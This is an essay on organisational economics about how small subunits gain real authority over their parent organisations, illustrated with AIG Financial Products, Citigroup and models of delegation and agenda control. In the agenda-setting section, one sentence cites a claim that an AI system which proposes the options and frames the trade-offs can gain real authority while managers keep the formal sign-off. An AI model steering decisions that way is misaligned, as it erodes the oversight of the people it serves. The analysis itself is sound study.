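# How semi-autonomous subunits gain de facto control over a parent organisation's decisions

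## What it means for a subunit to control its parent

A company's board has the right to reject any project that one of its divisions proposes. If the directors approve whatever the head of the division recommends because they have no time to study the projects, the head decides what the company builds, although the charter gives the head no such right.

A garrison, ministry or province can also come to decide questions that by law belong to the government above it. The Kwantung Army did this in 1931, when it seized Manchuria without orders from the cabinet in Tokyo.

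In both settings, the *parent* is the organisation or state with the legal right to direct a smaller body, the *subunit*, which has some freedom over its own budget, staff or methods. Economists treat the two as *principal* and *agent*. The principal delegates a task to the agent, and the two may have different interests and information. An organisation has no wishes apart from those of the people who decide for it, so "what the parent prefers" means what the people entitled to decide would choose.

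In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens, whoever holds that right. They note that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions. Each group could overrule the people below it, but holds back when those people know much more and want roughly similar things.

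A subunit has *de facto control* when its parent's decisions repeatedly follow the subunit's preferences where the two disagree, including on matters outside the subunit's remit (the tasks the parent gave it). This is a stronger condition than real authority over a single decision, which a division head has when the parent approves one of his projects with little scrutiny.

*Autonomy* is a subunit's freedom to decide its own affairs, and a unit can have a great deal of it without any say in what the parent does. Autonomy and influence over the parent can even conflict. *Taking Charge*, a study of a network made up mostly of local bank and insurance offices in a small Swedish town, reports that managers need headquarters' attention to win resources, but that this attention may lead headquarters to inspect and restrict what they do. The study also cites the political scientist Robert Dahl's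 definition of power, the ability to make others do things against their will, and remarks that subunit managers rarely have that kind of power over their superiors. Usually they have only some degree of influence. That seems the right starting assumption for any particular case, so anyone who claims that a small unit controls its parent needs to provide evidence for it.

### Four outcomes that look alike

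People use the phrase "took over" to mean quite different things when they talk about a unit and its parent. Sometimes they mean only that the unit runs its own affairs. A research laboratory that picks its own projects and hires its own scientists is highly autonomous, but its parent company may still borrow, merge and build factories without consulting it.

Sometimes the unit can block. The parent cannot act without its consent, so things stay as they are. A province with a veto over constitutional amendments can preserve the old constitution, but the veto does not let it write a new one. (Blocking shades into something stronger if the parent needs a decision so badly that it buys the province's consent with concessions elsewhere.)

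Only steering counts as de facto control. A subunit steers its parent when the parent does something because the subunit wants it and would not have done it otherwise.

Sometimes a unit ruins its parent without ever having controlled it. This outcome causes the most confusion, because such large damage looks like evidence of power. The collapse of American International Group (AIG) in 2008 is a good case to examine.

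### AIG Financial Products

AIG was the largest insurance organisation in the world. Its derivatives dealer, AIG Financial Products, was created in 1987 and based in Connecticut, with much of its business in London. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts the unit's staff at 428 on 30 September 2008. A New York Times article from that month, preserved as University of Leicester's *The Demise of AIG*, gives 377. AIG's *Form 10-K* for 2007, its annual report to the securities regulator, gives about 116,000 employees for the whole group at the end of that year, and Carrier Management (2017) gives the same number for the end of 2008. By either staff count, fewer than four AIG employees in a thousand worked in the unit.

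The unit sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to cover the buyer's loss if a debt goes unpaid. Some of the debts were bundles of American mortgages. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel Congress set up to investigate the crisis, the business depended on the unit's parent, AIG, which guaranteed its promises and had the highest possible credit rating. The contracts also required the unit to hand over collateral if the insured securities lost value or the rating agencies downgraded AIG. The unit had made no provision for a fall in value. When mortgage securities fell, the buyers demanded their collateral, and AIG had to provide the cash.

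The sums involved were very large for so few staff. In 2007 alone AIG booked a paper loss of $11.5 billion on these swaps, more than the $10.5 billion that its general insurance business earned that year. GAO's figures for the third quarter of 2008 show that swaps on mortgage-heavy bundles made up only about $72 billion of the unit's roughly $375 billion book. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress created to watch over the bailout money, found the "trigger and primary cause" of the collapse in Financial Products. It added that AIG was also losing cash through a programme that lent out its life insurers' securities and invested the proceeds in risky mortgage assets, and that each problem made the other worse. The panel thought the swaps alone would probably have sunk the firm. Government support eventually reached $182 billion.

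The evidence indicates that Financial Products did not control AIG. *Testimony of Martin J. Sullivan* (2010), by AIG's chief executive from 2005 to 2008, describes an ordinary reporting line in which Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, reported to the head of Financial Services, who reported to Sullivan. According to The New Republic's *Top Down*, Sullivan's predecessor, Maurice Greenberg, tightened his hold on the unit after its founder left, and in 2001 he chose Cassano to lead it, although on the outgoing head's recommendation. In 2008 AIG changed the unit's management. After the rescue it began closing the unit, with less resistance than would usually be expected from a unit that controlled its parent. By the end of 2009 the staff had fallen to 237 and the number of open derivative positions had fallen from 44,000 to 16,100.

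Financial Products had far too much autonomy, backed by AIG's credit. Cassano himself divided up the London operation's bonus pool. Mother Jones' *Why AIG Went Down* (2008) cites minutes of a March 2008 meeting at which the board's audit committee heard that the "root cause" of the trouble was the internal auditors' lack of "appropriate access" to the unit. In *Testimony of Robert E. Lewis* (2010), AIG's chief risk officer placed responsibility for risks within the business units themselves. Sullivan likewise testified that senior risk managers approved strategic decisions and that each unit then made its own choices. Both men were defending their records, and Sullivan's view that the risk controls were well designed is hard to reconcile with the Inquiry Commission's final report, which blamed the bailout largely on AIG's poor risk management (Insurance Journal, 2011). But the defenders and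 the critics agree that the unit, which AIG did not watch closely enough, made its own decisions.

The unit came closest to having leverage over AIG on the issue of pay. In early 2008, with the first big losses already on the books, AIG promised the unit's staff about $450 million in retention bonuses. Insurance Journal's *400 AIG Financial Unit Employees Promised $650 Million in Bonuses* (2009) reports that AIG said it had to pay to keep the talent. The employees had real but narrow bargaining power, which got them money but no say in how AIG ran its insurance companies.

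### A test of control

Four questions distinguish a subunit that controls its parent from one that only appears to. Did the parent and the subunit want different things? Did the parent give way more than once? Did it give way on matters outside the subunit's remit? What would the parent have lost by refusing?

A subunit's control over its parent can be seen only where the two disagree, because when they agree the unit gets its way whether or not it has control. Suppose a parent decides 100 matters, and on 80 of them it and the unit happen to want the same thing. A unit with no control gets its way 80 times, and a unit with complete control gets its way 100 times. Both counts are high, and only the 20 disputes distinguish the two cases. Aghion and Tirole call the chance that both sides favour the same project their "congruence". The higher it is, the fewer disputes there are to learn from.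 A parent that picks a loyal, like-minded person to run the unit will approve most of what the unit proposes, but those approvals won't show who is in charge.

Repetition matters because a single concession has too many possible explanations. The parent may have traded it for something, made a mistake, or not cared much.

Asking whether a subunit gets its way outside its remit helps avoid mistaking delegation for capture. If a company's tax department always gets its way on tax returns, the company has delegated that work. If the company also puts its factories where the tax department wants them, over the objections of the people who run the factories, that suggests capture.

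The consequences of refusing help to explain why the parent gave way. A parent that could have refused without loss but still agreed was probably indifferent or had changed its mind. If refusing meant losing a region, a product or the only people who understand a system, then yielding under protest points to control. The potential loss can also be less visible, as when a board that cannot judge the alternatives risks picking something worse if it rejects the proposal in front of it. A parent that sees good evidence and comes to agree with the unit has been persuaded, but if the unit is also the only source of that evidence, it is hard to tell persuasion from control.

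Financial Products passes the first test at most. The *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which defends Greenberg's record and so is hardly neutral, states that AIG's policy was for the unit to run a hedged business, one that offsets its risks. The Congressional Oversight Panel describes the mortgage swaps as a one-way bet. If both are right, the unit departed from what its parent wanted. Even so, AIG never gave way in a dispute, because it did not notice there was anything to dispute, and the departure affected only the unit's own line of business until the payments came due.

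These questions are hard to answer for historical cases because leaders' preferences leave few traces. The best evidence is a document from before the decision in which the parent's leaders state what they want, but often there isn't one. Afterwards they have reasons to misreport what they wanted, and may claim that they always intended a venture that went well or always opposed one that went badly.

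Parent organisations are also divided. A cabinet may oppose what an army on the frontier is doing while half the general staff at home supports it. If the army then gets its way, it may have overpowered the government, or it may have given one faction in the capital a victory over another. The record of decisions looks the same in both cases, even though the balance of power is different.

Anticipation also makes control harder to judge from past decisions. An obedient unit can have a perfect record of approvals because it proposes only what it expects the parent to accept. A powerful unit may never have to use its power openly, because the parent drops plans it expects the unit to resist. Neither case leaves a record of conflict. A young organisation, such as the deployment company that OpenAI set up in 2026 to install its models in client businesses, has had little time to build up any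 record, so a judgement about control has to rest mostly on what would be lost by refusal.

### Why headcount is a poor measure

A subunit's power depends on what the rest of the organisation would lose without it, whereas headcount measures how much labour it uses. If a unit has a few hundred people in an organisation of a hundred thousand, its size is not enough to conclude that it cannot matter much, or, after a disaster, that it must have been secretly in charge.

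At Citigroup, the subunit was even smaller than at AIG. The Inquiry Commission describes a desk in its investment bank that one of its heads remembered as "eight guys and a Bloomberg" terminal. The desk packaged mortgage securities and sold some of them as short-term paper, with a promise that Citigroup's main bank would buy the paper if nobody else would. A committee responsible for new products approved the promises as low risk, but they later caused losses that helped bring the whole conglomerate close to failure. Although the desk could do this much harm, it could not override the bank's treasury department indefinitely. The treasury department had capped the total, and after it granted one last exception, the desk stopped writing new promises.

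Financial measures are a somewhat better guide to a subunit's control than staff numbers, but revenue and profit can give different pictures. AIG's financial services segment, which included Financial Products, brought in 8 percent of group revenue from 2004 to 2006, against nearly 90 percent for insurance. Yet Financial Products' own share of operating income rose from 4.2 percent in 1999 to 17.5 percent in 2005, according to the article reproduced by the University of Leicester. Executives may well hesitate to oppose a unit that earns more than a sixth of their profit, but a reason to yield is not evidence that they did. A large workforce doesn't guarantee influence either, since even tens of thousands of workers may have almost no say if the parent can replace them within a month.

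Five mechanisms can give a small unit more weight than its size suggests. A unit that knows more than its parent and makes the first proposal can win approval for things that nobody above it can check. Low *substitutability*, meaning the parent could not easily get the unit's contribution elsewhere, makes it harder for the parent to refuse the unit, which can slow down or leave in response. A unit that acts first can present its parent with a *fait accompli*, an unauthorised act that is hard to undo by the time the parent can rule on it. Guaranteed seats or a veto in the parent's institutions can give a unit *voting power*, the chance that its vote decides the outcome, well above its share of the votes. A unit with its own money and recruits can keep operating when the parent disapproves, and may in time supply the people who run the parent.

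## Knowing more and proposing first

Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model of a board that approves whatever a division recommends. Their model lets us calculate how often a unit with no formal right to decide will decide anyway, and what would change that.

### How an uninformed parent comes to agree

In the model, the unit looks into at least three possible projects, and the organisation can carry out one or none. Each project would bring the parent a profit and the unit a private benefit, such as perks, experience or a chance to show ability. Doing nothing brings both zero. At the start all the projects look the same, and some would be so bad that neither side wants to choose blindly.

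The unit and the parent can both investigate the projects. The unit learns every project's payoff with probability *e*, and otherwise learns nothing. The parent does the same with probability *E*. Raising either probability takes effort, and each further increase takes more effort than the last.

If the parent learns the payoffs, it picks its own favourite, whatever the unit proposes. If only the unit learns them, it proposes its own favourite and the parent accepts, because the proposal benefits the parent on average and choosing blindly could be disastrous. If neither learns them, no option is adopted.

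Two congruence parameters, α and β, measure what share of the gain from its favourite project each side can still expect when the other side chooses. Let *B* be the parent's profit from its favourite project and *b* the unit's benefit from its own favourite. The parent can expect α*B* when the unit's favourite goes ahead, and the unit can expect β*b* when the parent's favourite does. Both parameters are above 0 and at most 1. In the simplest case, only two projects are worth considering, each side gains from just one of them, and α and β both equal the chance that the two sides gain from the same one.

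The expected payoffs of the parent (the principal, P) and the unit (the agent, A) are then

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E\,\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

where the last term in each line is the cost of investigating. The first term covers the cases in which the parent knows enough to choose, and the second covers those in which only the unit does.

Suppose *E* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.8. The parent decides with probability 0.30. The unit decides when it knows the payoffs and the parent doesn't, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. No project goes ahead with the remaining probability of 0.14. So a project goes ahead on 86 out of every 100 occasions, and the unit chooses 56 of those 86 projects, or about 65 percent.

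The parent would have chosen some of these projects anyway. But when it prefers a different project to the one the unit proposes, it overrules the unit only if it has learned the payoffs, which happens three times in ten. In the other seven cases, the unit gets its way even though it has no formal right to decide.

An uninformed parent would reject all of the unit's proposals if the unit's favourite projects lost the parent money on average. Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where one of the plausible projects is loss-making. If the unit can prove what a project would pay, the parent can refuse to approve any proposal until the unit shows that it isn't the loss-maker. The parent still doesn't get its favourite project, but it avoids the loss-making one.

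### Why checking less can pay

A parent with more units to supervise has less time for each. In the version of Aghion and Tirole's model with several units, the parent's cost depends on its total effort, so checking three units with *E* = 0.1 each costs the same as checking one with *E* = 0.3. The table shows how decisions in one unit change with *E* and *e*. The inputs are illustrative, with *B* set at 100, and the profits exclude the cost of investigating.

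| Parent's chance of knowing (*E*) | Unit's chance of knowing (*e*) | Parent decides | Unit decides | Nothing happens | Unit's share of projects chosen | Parent's profit if α = 0.6 | Parent's profit if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 25% | 72 | 78 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 65% | 64 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 88% | 53 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 89% | 59 | 83 |

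If *E* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the unit works no harder, the unit's share of the choices rises to 88 percent and the parent is worse off. But the unit now has more reason to work harder, because its knowledge affects the outcome only when the parent is ignorant. A division head who expects headquarters to redo his analysis has little reason to do it well. Raising *e* is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to the unit, which is 0.4*b* when *E* is 0.6 and 0.9*b* when *E* is 0.1.

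Closer supervision therefore gives the parent more control but fewer proposals to choose from. In the table, a parent that shares most of its unit's aims (α = 0.9) earns 83 when it checks lightly and the unit works hard, but 80 when it checks more and the unit makes less effort. With α = 0.6, moving from closer to lighter checking lowers profit from 64 to 59, even though the unit works harder. A parent that trusts its unit may give up real authority on purpose, and this should not be mistaken for capture.

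The value to the parent of raising *E* is (1 − α*e*)*B*, which shrinks as the unit becomes better informed. When the parent checks less, the unit investigates more, which makes checking worth even less. Aghion and Tirole assume that the two efforts settle at stable levels, but a small increase in the parent's workload can still shift real authority by more than the lost hours alone would.

They reach the odd conclusion that an organisation's best size always leaves the boss with too many subordinates. One more employee would lose the firm money if everyone's behaviour stayed the same, but an overloaded boss can credibly promise not to interfere. In a footnote, they consider whether the boss could promise to play golf instead, and reject the idea because nobody would believe her.

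The unit may also benefit from the parent's ignorance. Suppose the unit has early information that would make the parent's investigation easier. The unit gets β*b* if the parent learns the payoffs and can expect *eb* if it doesn't, so it gains from sharing only if β is greater than *e*. With *e* = 0.8, even a unit that would get three quarters of its best outcome from the parent's favourite project does better by withholding the information.

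Giving the unit the formal right to decide removes this motive in the basic model, because the parent can no longer use what it learns to overrule the unit. (Aghion and Tirole doubt that the result would hold so neatly if money also motivated the unit.)

### Asking for advice or handing over the decision

Some parent organisations can't investigate at all, so they can either ask the unit what it knows and then decide, or let the unit decide. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares these two options.

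A worked example shows why asking can be the worse choice. A company has to choose the capacity of a new plant. Demand is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the unit knows the value. The parent wants capacity to match demand, but the unit wants it to be 10 higher. (In a similar model of a ministry, Liang gives the example of officials who want more budget than they need so that they can have more subordinates.) The parent's loss is the square of the difference between capacity and demand.

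If the parent delegates, the unit always builds 10 too much and the loss is 100. If the parent asks for the demand figure instead, it can't take the answer literally, because the unit would add 10. If it subtracts 10 from every answer, the unit will add 20. The parent therefore can't believe exact figures, only vague reports. The most informative arrangement has two reports, "low" for demand under 30 and "high" for demand above 30. The parent builds 15 after a low report and 65 after a high one. When demand is exactly 30, the unit wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The parent's average loss is about 308, about three times its loss from delegating.

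If the unit wants 30 more than demand, delegation is no longer the parent's best choice. The parent loses 900 by delegating, and it can't believe any report from the unit. If it ignores the unit and builds 50, it loses only 833 on average.

Foerster and Habermacher describe Dessein's finding as a choice between losing information and losing control. The parent often does better to delegate, but when its objectives differ considerably from the unit's, it may prefer to keep the decision and rely on noisy reports. Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the unit's choice usually leaves the parent worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One reason is that a unit that fears rejection will shift its proposals towards what the parent will accept, which makes them less informative.

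Many decisions only need a yes or a no, and for these the parent's formal right to decide can give it no real control. In the model in *Accept or Reject*, the unit recommends its strong cases and some weak ones, but includes enough strong cases that an uninformed parent does best to approve whatever the unit recommends. The outcome is the same as if the parent had delegated the decision. A more biased unit gets more bad projects approved.

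Dessein's comparison takes the unit's knowledge as given, but experts choose what to study. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, a later article in the American Economic Review, points out that an expert who will make the decision learns only what serves his own aims. If he does that when he has to persuade someone else, that person will discount his advice. In some circumstances, the need to persuade leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both sides, which makes asking for his advice better than delegating the decision to him.

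### Take it or leave it

A unit that controls which proposals come to a vote has power over its parent even if the parent knows everything the unit knows. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied public bodies that put a budget to local voters. They assumed that the official who writes the proposal, such as a school superintendent, wants the largest possible budget. The voters can accept or reject the proposal but can't amend it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law applies.

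Suppose a city council would like to spend 100 on a department and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If it rejects the department's proposal, the budget falls back to 40. That is 60 below what the council wants, so it will accept anything up to 60 above, and the department asks for 160. The department could get 200 if the fallback were zero, but only 110 if it were 90. If the fallback is 100 or more, the department can't get more than the fallback.

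So a department can gain from having a terrible fallback. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on a new one, although the best size for the new bridge under a standard cost-benefit analysis is the same either way. They applied the same reasoning to bills then before the US Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. They argued that if Congress would never allow a programme to lapse, a zero base could strengthen the agency, and a fallback above zero would control its budget better.

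Anyone who draws up the options can have the same power. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

The voting model assumes that there is one vote, that everybody turns out, and that the official knows exactly what each voter will accept. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, admits that it "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The numbers in the example are best read as the most an official could extract. An official who isn't sure of the council's limit would probably ask for less than 160, because a rejection would leave him with 40.

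### Evidence from laboratories and firms

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting for the proposals that subordinates hold back. They also suggest looking at who benefits from a decision, or at which people in the organisation others try to win over.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a natural test, although their article reported no results from it. Oregon school districts could levy a certain amount without asking voters, based on what they spent in 1916 and raised by 6 percent a year. Districts that spent little in 1916 therefore had a low fallback, in many cases zero. The test is promising because no current official chose the fallback. If officials exploit their control of proposals, districts with a low fallback should spend more today than otherwise similar ones, but if rivals can freely offer voters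 alternatives, the 1916 figure should make no difference.

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had an uninformed principal either hand the decision to an informed agent or keep it and listen to the agent's unverifiable messages. In one game, delegation left both players worse off than if the principal kept control, even if the agent's messages were useless. Principals almost always kept control in that game, and agents told the truth. In the other game, principals chose delegation significantly more often than communication. People can apparently tell when giving up authority is worthwhile, at least when the experimenter has set out the payoffs for them.

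An experiment by Brandts and Cooper (2025) fits poorly with the theory of slanted reports. The agents had private information and needed to coordinate. The experimenters varied who chose the actions (a manager or the agents), how participants could communicate (structured messages, free chat or not at all), and who could talk to whom. Averaged over all the situations tested, the group did better than the safe option only when the manager kept control and all three participants could chat freely. This arrangement worked because the agents rarely lied about what they knew. If people in real organisations are as honest, a parent loses less by relying on its unit's reports than the plant example implies. But laboratory subjects don't have careers or departments to protect, so the result may not apply to a division head defending his budget.

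Evidence from actual firms is more indirect. In *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2013) surveyed research on decentralisation and found that trust, which they treat as a stand-in for shared preferences, helps explain delegation, as the model predicts. Competition, workers' skills and information technology also seem to encourage delegation. But the survey reports substantial gaps between the theory and the empirical work. How much a firm delegates also does not show who wins when headquarters and a division disagree.

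Drawing on interviews, a researcher who also runs a multinational's subsidiary writes in Ivey Business Journal that subsidiary managers tend to trust their own reading of local conditions over headquarters'. One manager said he sometimes departed from company policy on customers' credit because waiting for approval could lose him the deal. Subsidiaries that missed their targets came under more scrutiny than those that beat them, and the trust that successful subsidiaries earned could turn into complacency. Aghion and Tirole's model similarly implies that a parent with good measures of performance can rely on rewards and check less. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where headquarters managed mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but involved itself closely in aerospace, aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to judge.

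The parts of the mechanism are plausible, and some have experimental or statistical support. The calculations above show how control could arise, but they can't establish how often it does, and none of the evidence shows a small unit repeatedly prevailing over its parent because it knows more.

### Where the advantage fails

A second source of information makes the parent's position much stronger. In the original example, *E* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.8. If a second department learns the payoffs half the time and reports them honestly, the parent lacks the facts only when both its own investigation and that department fail, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The unit then decides with probability 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, and its share of the choices falls from 65 percent to about 30 percent. The unit would also have less reason to investigate, which would undo some of the parent's gain.

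The second source's interests must differ from the unit's, or at least be ones the parent understands. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know less about a ballot measure than about existing policy and aren't sure what the measure's sponsor wants. The model included credible endorsements, since a voter who hasn't read a measure can still learn something from who supports it. For a parent, the equivalent might be a rival division's opinion of the proposal.

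Adding more owners, as opposed to more sources of information, can increase the unit's control over decisions. If several partners share the profits equally, each gains a fraction of what a better decision would earn, so each has less reason to investigate and may leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that, under ordinary assumptions about costs, this gives the unit more real authority. Partners who want different things may investigate more carefully, but the unit can sometimes play them off against each other.

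Audits help most when both sides know beforehand what would count as wrongdoing, and much less when the question is which of several lawful strategies the company should follow. Aghion and Tirole note that more checking discourages a unit from looking for good projects, but always improves behaviour in cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion. AIG may also have been a case where more checking would have improved behaviour. If its policy really was that Financial Products should hedge its risks, an auditor with proper access could have looked for unhedged swaps without discouraging the unit from looking for legitimate business.

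A unit also tends to know little outside its remit. A tax department's expertise won't help it decide where the factories go, unless the board relies on its figures to compare the sites. Units that supply the information for other people's decisions, such as a finance department that prepares all the forecasts, are more likely to gain control through what they know. For most others, superior knowledge explains their real authority over their own work better than any control of the parent.

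In Aghion and Tirole's analysis of urgent decisions, the parent can keep investigating a proposal, but each month of delay costs a month of profit. The sooner the opportunity will expire, the more likely the parent is to approve after little or no review. A unit may therefore want to submit a proposal late if the parent would dislike it, and a parent that knows this should be suspicious of late proposals. Directors who don't examine the accounts until the annual report arrives usually have to approve the report.

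A parent that can wait has more choice, but it needs a tolerable fallback in the meantime. It may also matter whether the parent is one person or a committee. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which the agenda setter can make one proposal after another, adjusting each to the result of the last vote. Under fairly broad conditions, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the legislators see what she is doing. She needs several voters for this, so that she can form a different majority each time. A single owner who prefers the fallback to the proposal can keep rejecting it.

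## Being hard to replace

An owner can keep rejecting a unit's proposals only if the company can manage without whatever the unit might withhold in response. Better information doesn't remove this dependence, so a board may know exactly what its only team of repair engineers wants, and why, and still give way because nobody else can keep the machines running.

### Power as the other side's dependence

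Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling people or groups powerful without saying over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and argued that it equals B's dependence on A:

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA} \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

B's dependence on A increases with how much B wants what A can supply or withhold. It decreases if B can easily get the same things elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. A can also depend on B in the same way, so a unit and its parent can each have a great deal of power over the other.

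Emerson gave only the directions of these effects, but a bargaining example can illustrate them with numbers. Suppose a company earns 100 a year from a product that only one of its units can maintain. If the unit's staff left, the company would earn nothing from the product and the staff would earn 20 elsewhere. Together the two sides earn 80 more if the staff stay. If they split that gain equally, the staff get 60 (their 20 plus half of the 80) and the company keeps 40.

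Then a second supplier appears, which could maintain the product at a price that would leave the company with 70. Staying together is now worth only 10 more than separating, so the staff get 25, even though they do the same work as before and the company may never hire the supplier.

Let *V* be the value of the work, *d*<sub>P</sub> what the parent would have without the unit, and *d*<sub>U</sub> what the unit's staff would have without the parent. The staff then receive

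$$d_U + \tfrac{1}{2}(V - d_P - d_U)$$

and every improvement of 1 in the parent's fallback costs them 0.5.

A replacement is worth less to the parent if it takes years to arrange. The table ignores interest and assumes that the agreement lasts five years and that the company earns nothing from the product until the new supplier is ready.

| Second supplier | Company's average fallback per year | Staff get | Company keeps |
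|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Ready after three years | 28 | 46 | 54 |
| Ready after one year | 56 | 32 | 68 |
| Ready now | 70 | 25 | 75 |

The staff could also take their gain in decisions instead of money. With no second supplier, they could accept the 20 they would earn elsewhere and ask for decisions that cost the company 40 a year, such as putting a factory in their home town. The company would be no worse off than if it had paid them 60. Once a second supplier is ready, they could ask only for decisions that cost the company 5 a year.

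Emerson deliberately treated power as extending beyond the activity that creates it. In one of his examples, a person who depends on someone else for love and respect lets that person draw him into crime. If organisations work the same way, a unit that the parent needs for one task could influence decisions far outside its remit.

But Emerson also explained why organisations often prevent this. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time, because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. If the dean told the lecturer to polish his car, the faculty would side with the lecturer. An engineering unit that demanded a factory in its home town might likewise unite the other departments against it.

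The weaker side can improve its position by wanting less of what the stronger side supplies, finding another source, cutting off the stronger side's alternatives, or giving the stronger side more reason to value the relationship. Emerson observed that a group's most valued members are often the least dependent on it and therefore the first to leave, so groups offer them status or money to stay. AIG's retention bonuses at Financial Products fit this description. Such payments are a concession, but they also give the staff more to lose by leaving.

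### What makes a department powerful

In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), the French sociologist Michel Crozier described a state factory where rules settled nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could deal with breakdowns, which gave them power beyond their formal rank. The rules added to this power by removing most of the other uncertainties that someone else might have controlled. However, control over when a machine will run again is much narrower than control over what the factory makes.

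Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that he got the idea for his research from a textbook footnote about Crozier's forthcoming book. He and four colleagues at the University of Alberta turned it into a general theory of why some departments have more say than others. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) traces power to the division of labour. Departments gain power by controlling "strategic contingencies", the things other departments need to do their own work.

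In this theory, a department's power depends on three main things. A department gains power by coping with uncertainty for other departments, as a purchasing department does when it keeps a factory supplied through a shortage. It also gains power by being central, which can mean that its work connects to many other departments (*pervasiveness*) or that the organisation would soon suffer if the work stopped (*immediacy*). Finally, it has to be hard to replace. An internal legal department is unlikely to be powerful if outside lawyers could do all its work at an acceptable price.

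Hinings and colleagues tested the theory in 1974 on small breweries and packaging factories, which had simple and similar departmental structures. They collected data in several ways on four departments in each of seven firms. Lucas (1983), in *Organizational Power and the Information Services Department*, reports that they found coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, being hard to substitute, and pervasiveness. Coping alone was not enough, and powerful departments tended to score at least moderately on more than one factor.

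Being hard to substitute therefore came only third. This fits Emerson's account, because a company may have only one archivist who can read its founder's handwriting and still not care much if he resigns. But the exact order of the factors is not very certain, because the data cover only 28 departments in seven small firms.

Lucas applied the theory to 136 managers in 40 plants belonging to three manufacturing companies, asking them to rate five departments on scales from 1 to 7. The managers rated computing the least powerful, at 3.43 against 5.70 for production, and judged it the second-easiest department to replace. Lucas had expected computing to be powerful, because a company that dismissed its computer staff would face chaos, made worse by how badly they tended to document their systems.

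People can rely on a department every day without giving it much influence, particularly if its work is routine. The managers said they depended on accounting (5.43) almost as much as on production (5.64) and much more than on marketing (3.95), yet they gave accounting less influence over the plant's decisions than marketing (4.19 against 4.95). They thought accounting the easiest department to replace, which may be part of the reason, but marketing scored only slightly higher on being hard to replace (4.55 against 4.17). The gap was much larger on coping with uncertainty from outside the firm, where marketing scored 5.84 and accounting 3.48.

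Marketing's high score agrees with an earlier study by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In that study, which *Power within organizations* (2012) discusses, managers in most of the industrial firms considered sales the most powerful department. Sales staff deal with customers, whose demands the rest of the firm cannot ignore or fully predict. Production came first in Lucas's study, possibly because he questioned managers in plants, some of which shared a central marketing organisation.

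Lucas collected all his data at one time, so his results are consistent with the theory but do not show that its factors cause power. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory of Power*, tested a modified version with 54 administrators at five universities. In her version, the effect of the factors depends on how far the department controls something that others need. She found partial support for it.

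### Outside grants and university budgets

Ratings by colleagues may reflect little more than reputation. In two 1974 articles, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik checked them against actual decisions by studying 29 departments at the University of Illinois and 13 years of the university's budgets.

They asked each department head to rate every department's power on an eight-point scale, and defined power as the ability to bring decisions closer to what the department wanted. They also counted each department's seats on important university committees. The ratings correlated fairly well with the seat counts, at 0.61 for all the committees together and 0.62 for the university research board.

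Pfeffer and Salancik then compared these measures with each department's share of the general funds, the money that administrators could allocate most freely. More powerful departments got larger shares, even after the researchers controlled for teaching workload. Workload also had a significant effect, so the university was partly following its ordinary rules.

The department heads ranked graduate students as the most important contribution a department made to the university, and outside grants and contracts only fourth. But a department's power was strongly associated with its share of the university's restricted funds (outside money tied to particular purposes) and with the proportion of its staff paid from such funds. Departments that brought in outside money seem to have also gained a stronger claim on the university's own budget.

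This is close to what Emerson's theory predicts, if the university valued the grants and could not easily have raised the money without those departments. Causation could also run the other way, because a department with seats on the research board may find it easier to win research money. Most likely the grants and the seats reinforce each other.

### Subsidiaries that headquarters needs

A foreign subsidiary may have things its headquarters cannot easily buy, such as good relations with the officials who award public contracts. *Subsidiary Initiative Taking in Multinational Corporations* (Dörrenbacher and Gammelgaard, 2016) reviews several sources of this kind of power. A subsidiary in a large or growing market has a good argument for investment. One that supplies the rest of the group gains power if moving its work elsewhere would mean writing off a lot of earlier spending. The paper cites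 a 2014 study by Mudambi and colleagues, which found that this last kind of power affects the multinational's strategic decisions. Such influence goes beyond getting a larger budget, but it can still fall well short of determining those decisions.

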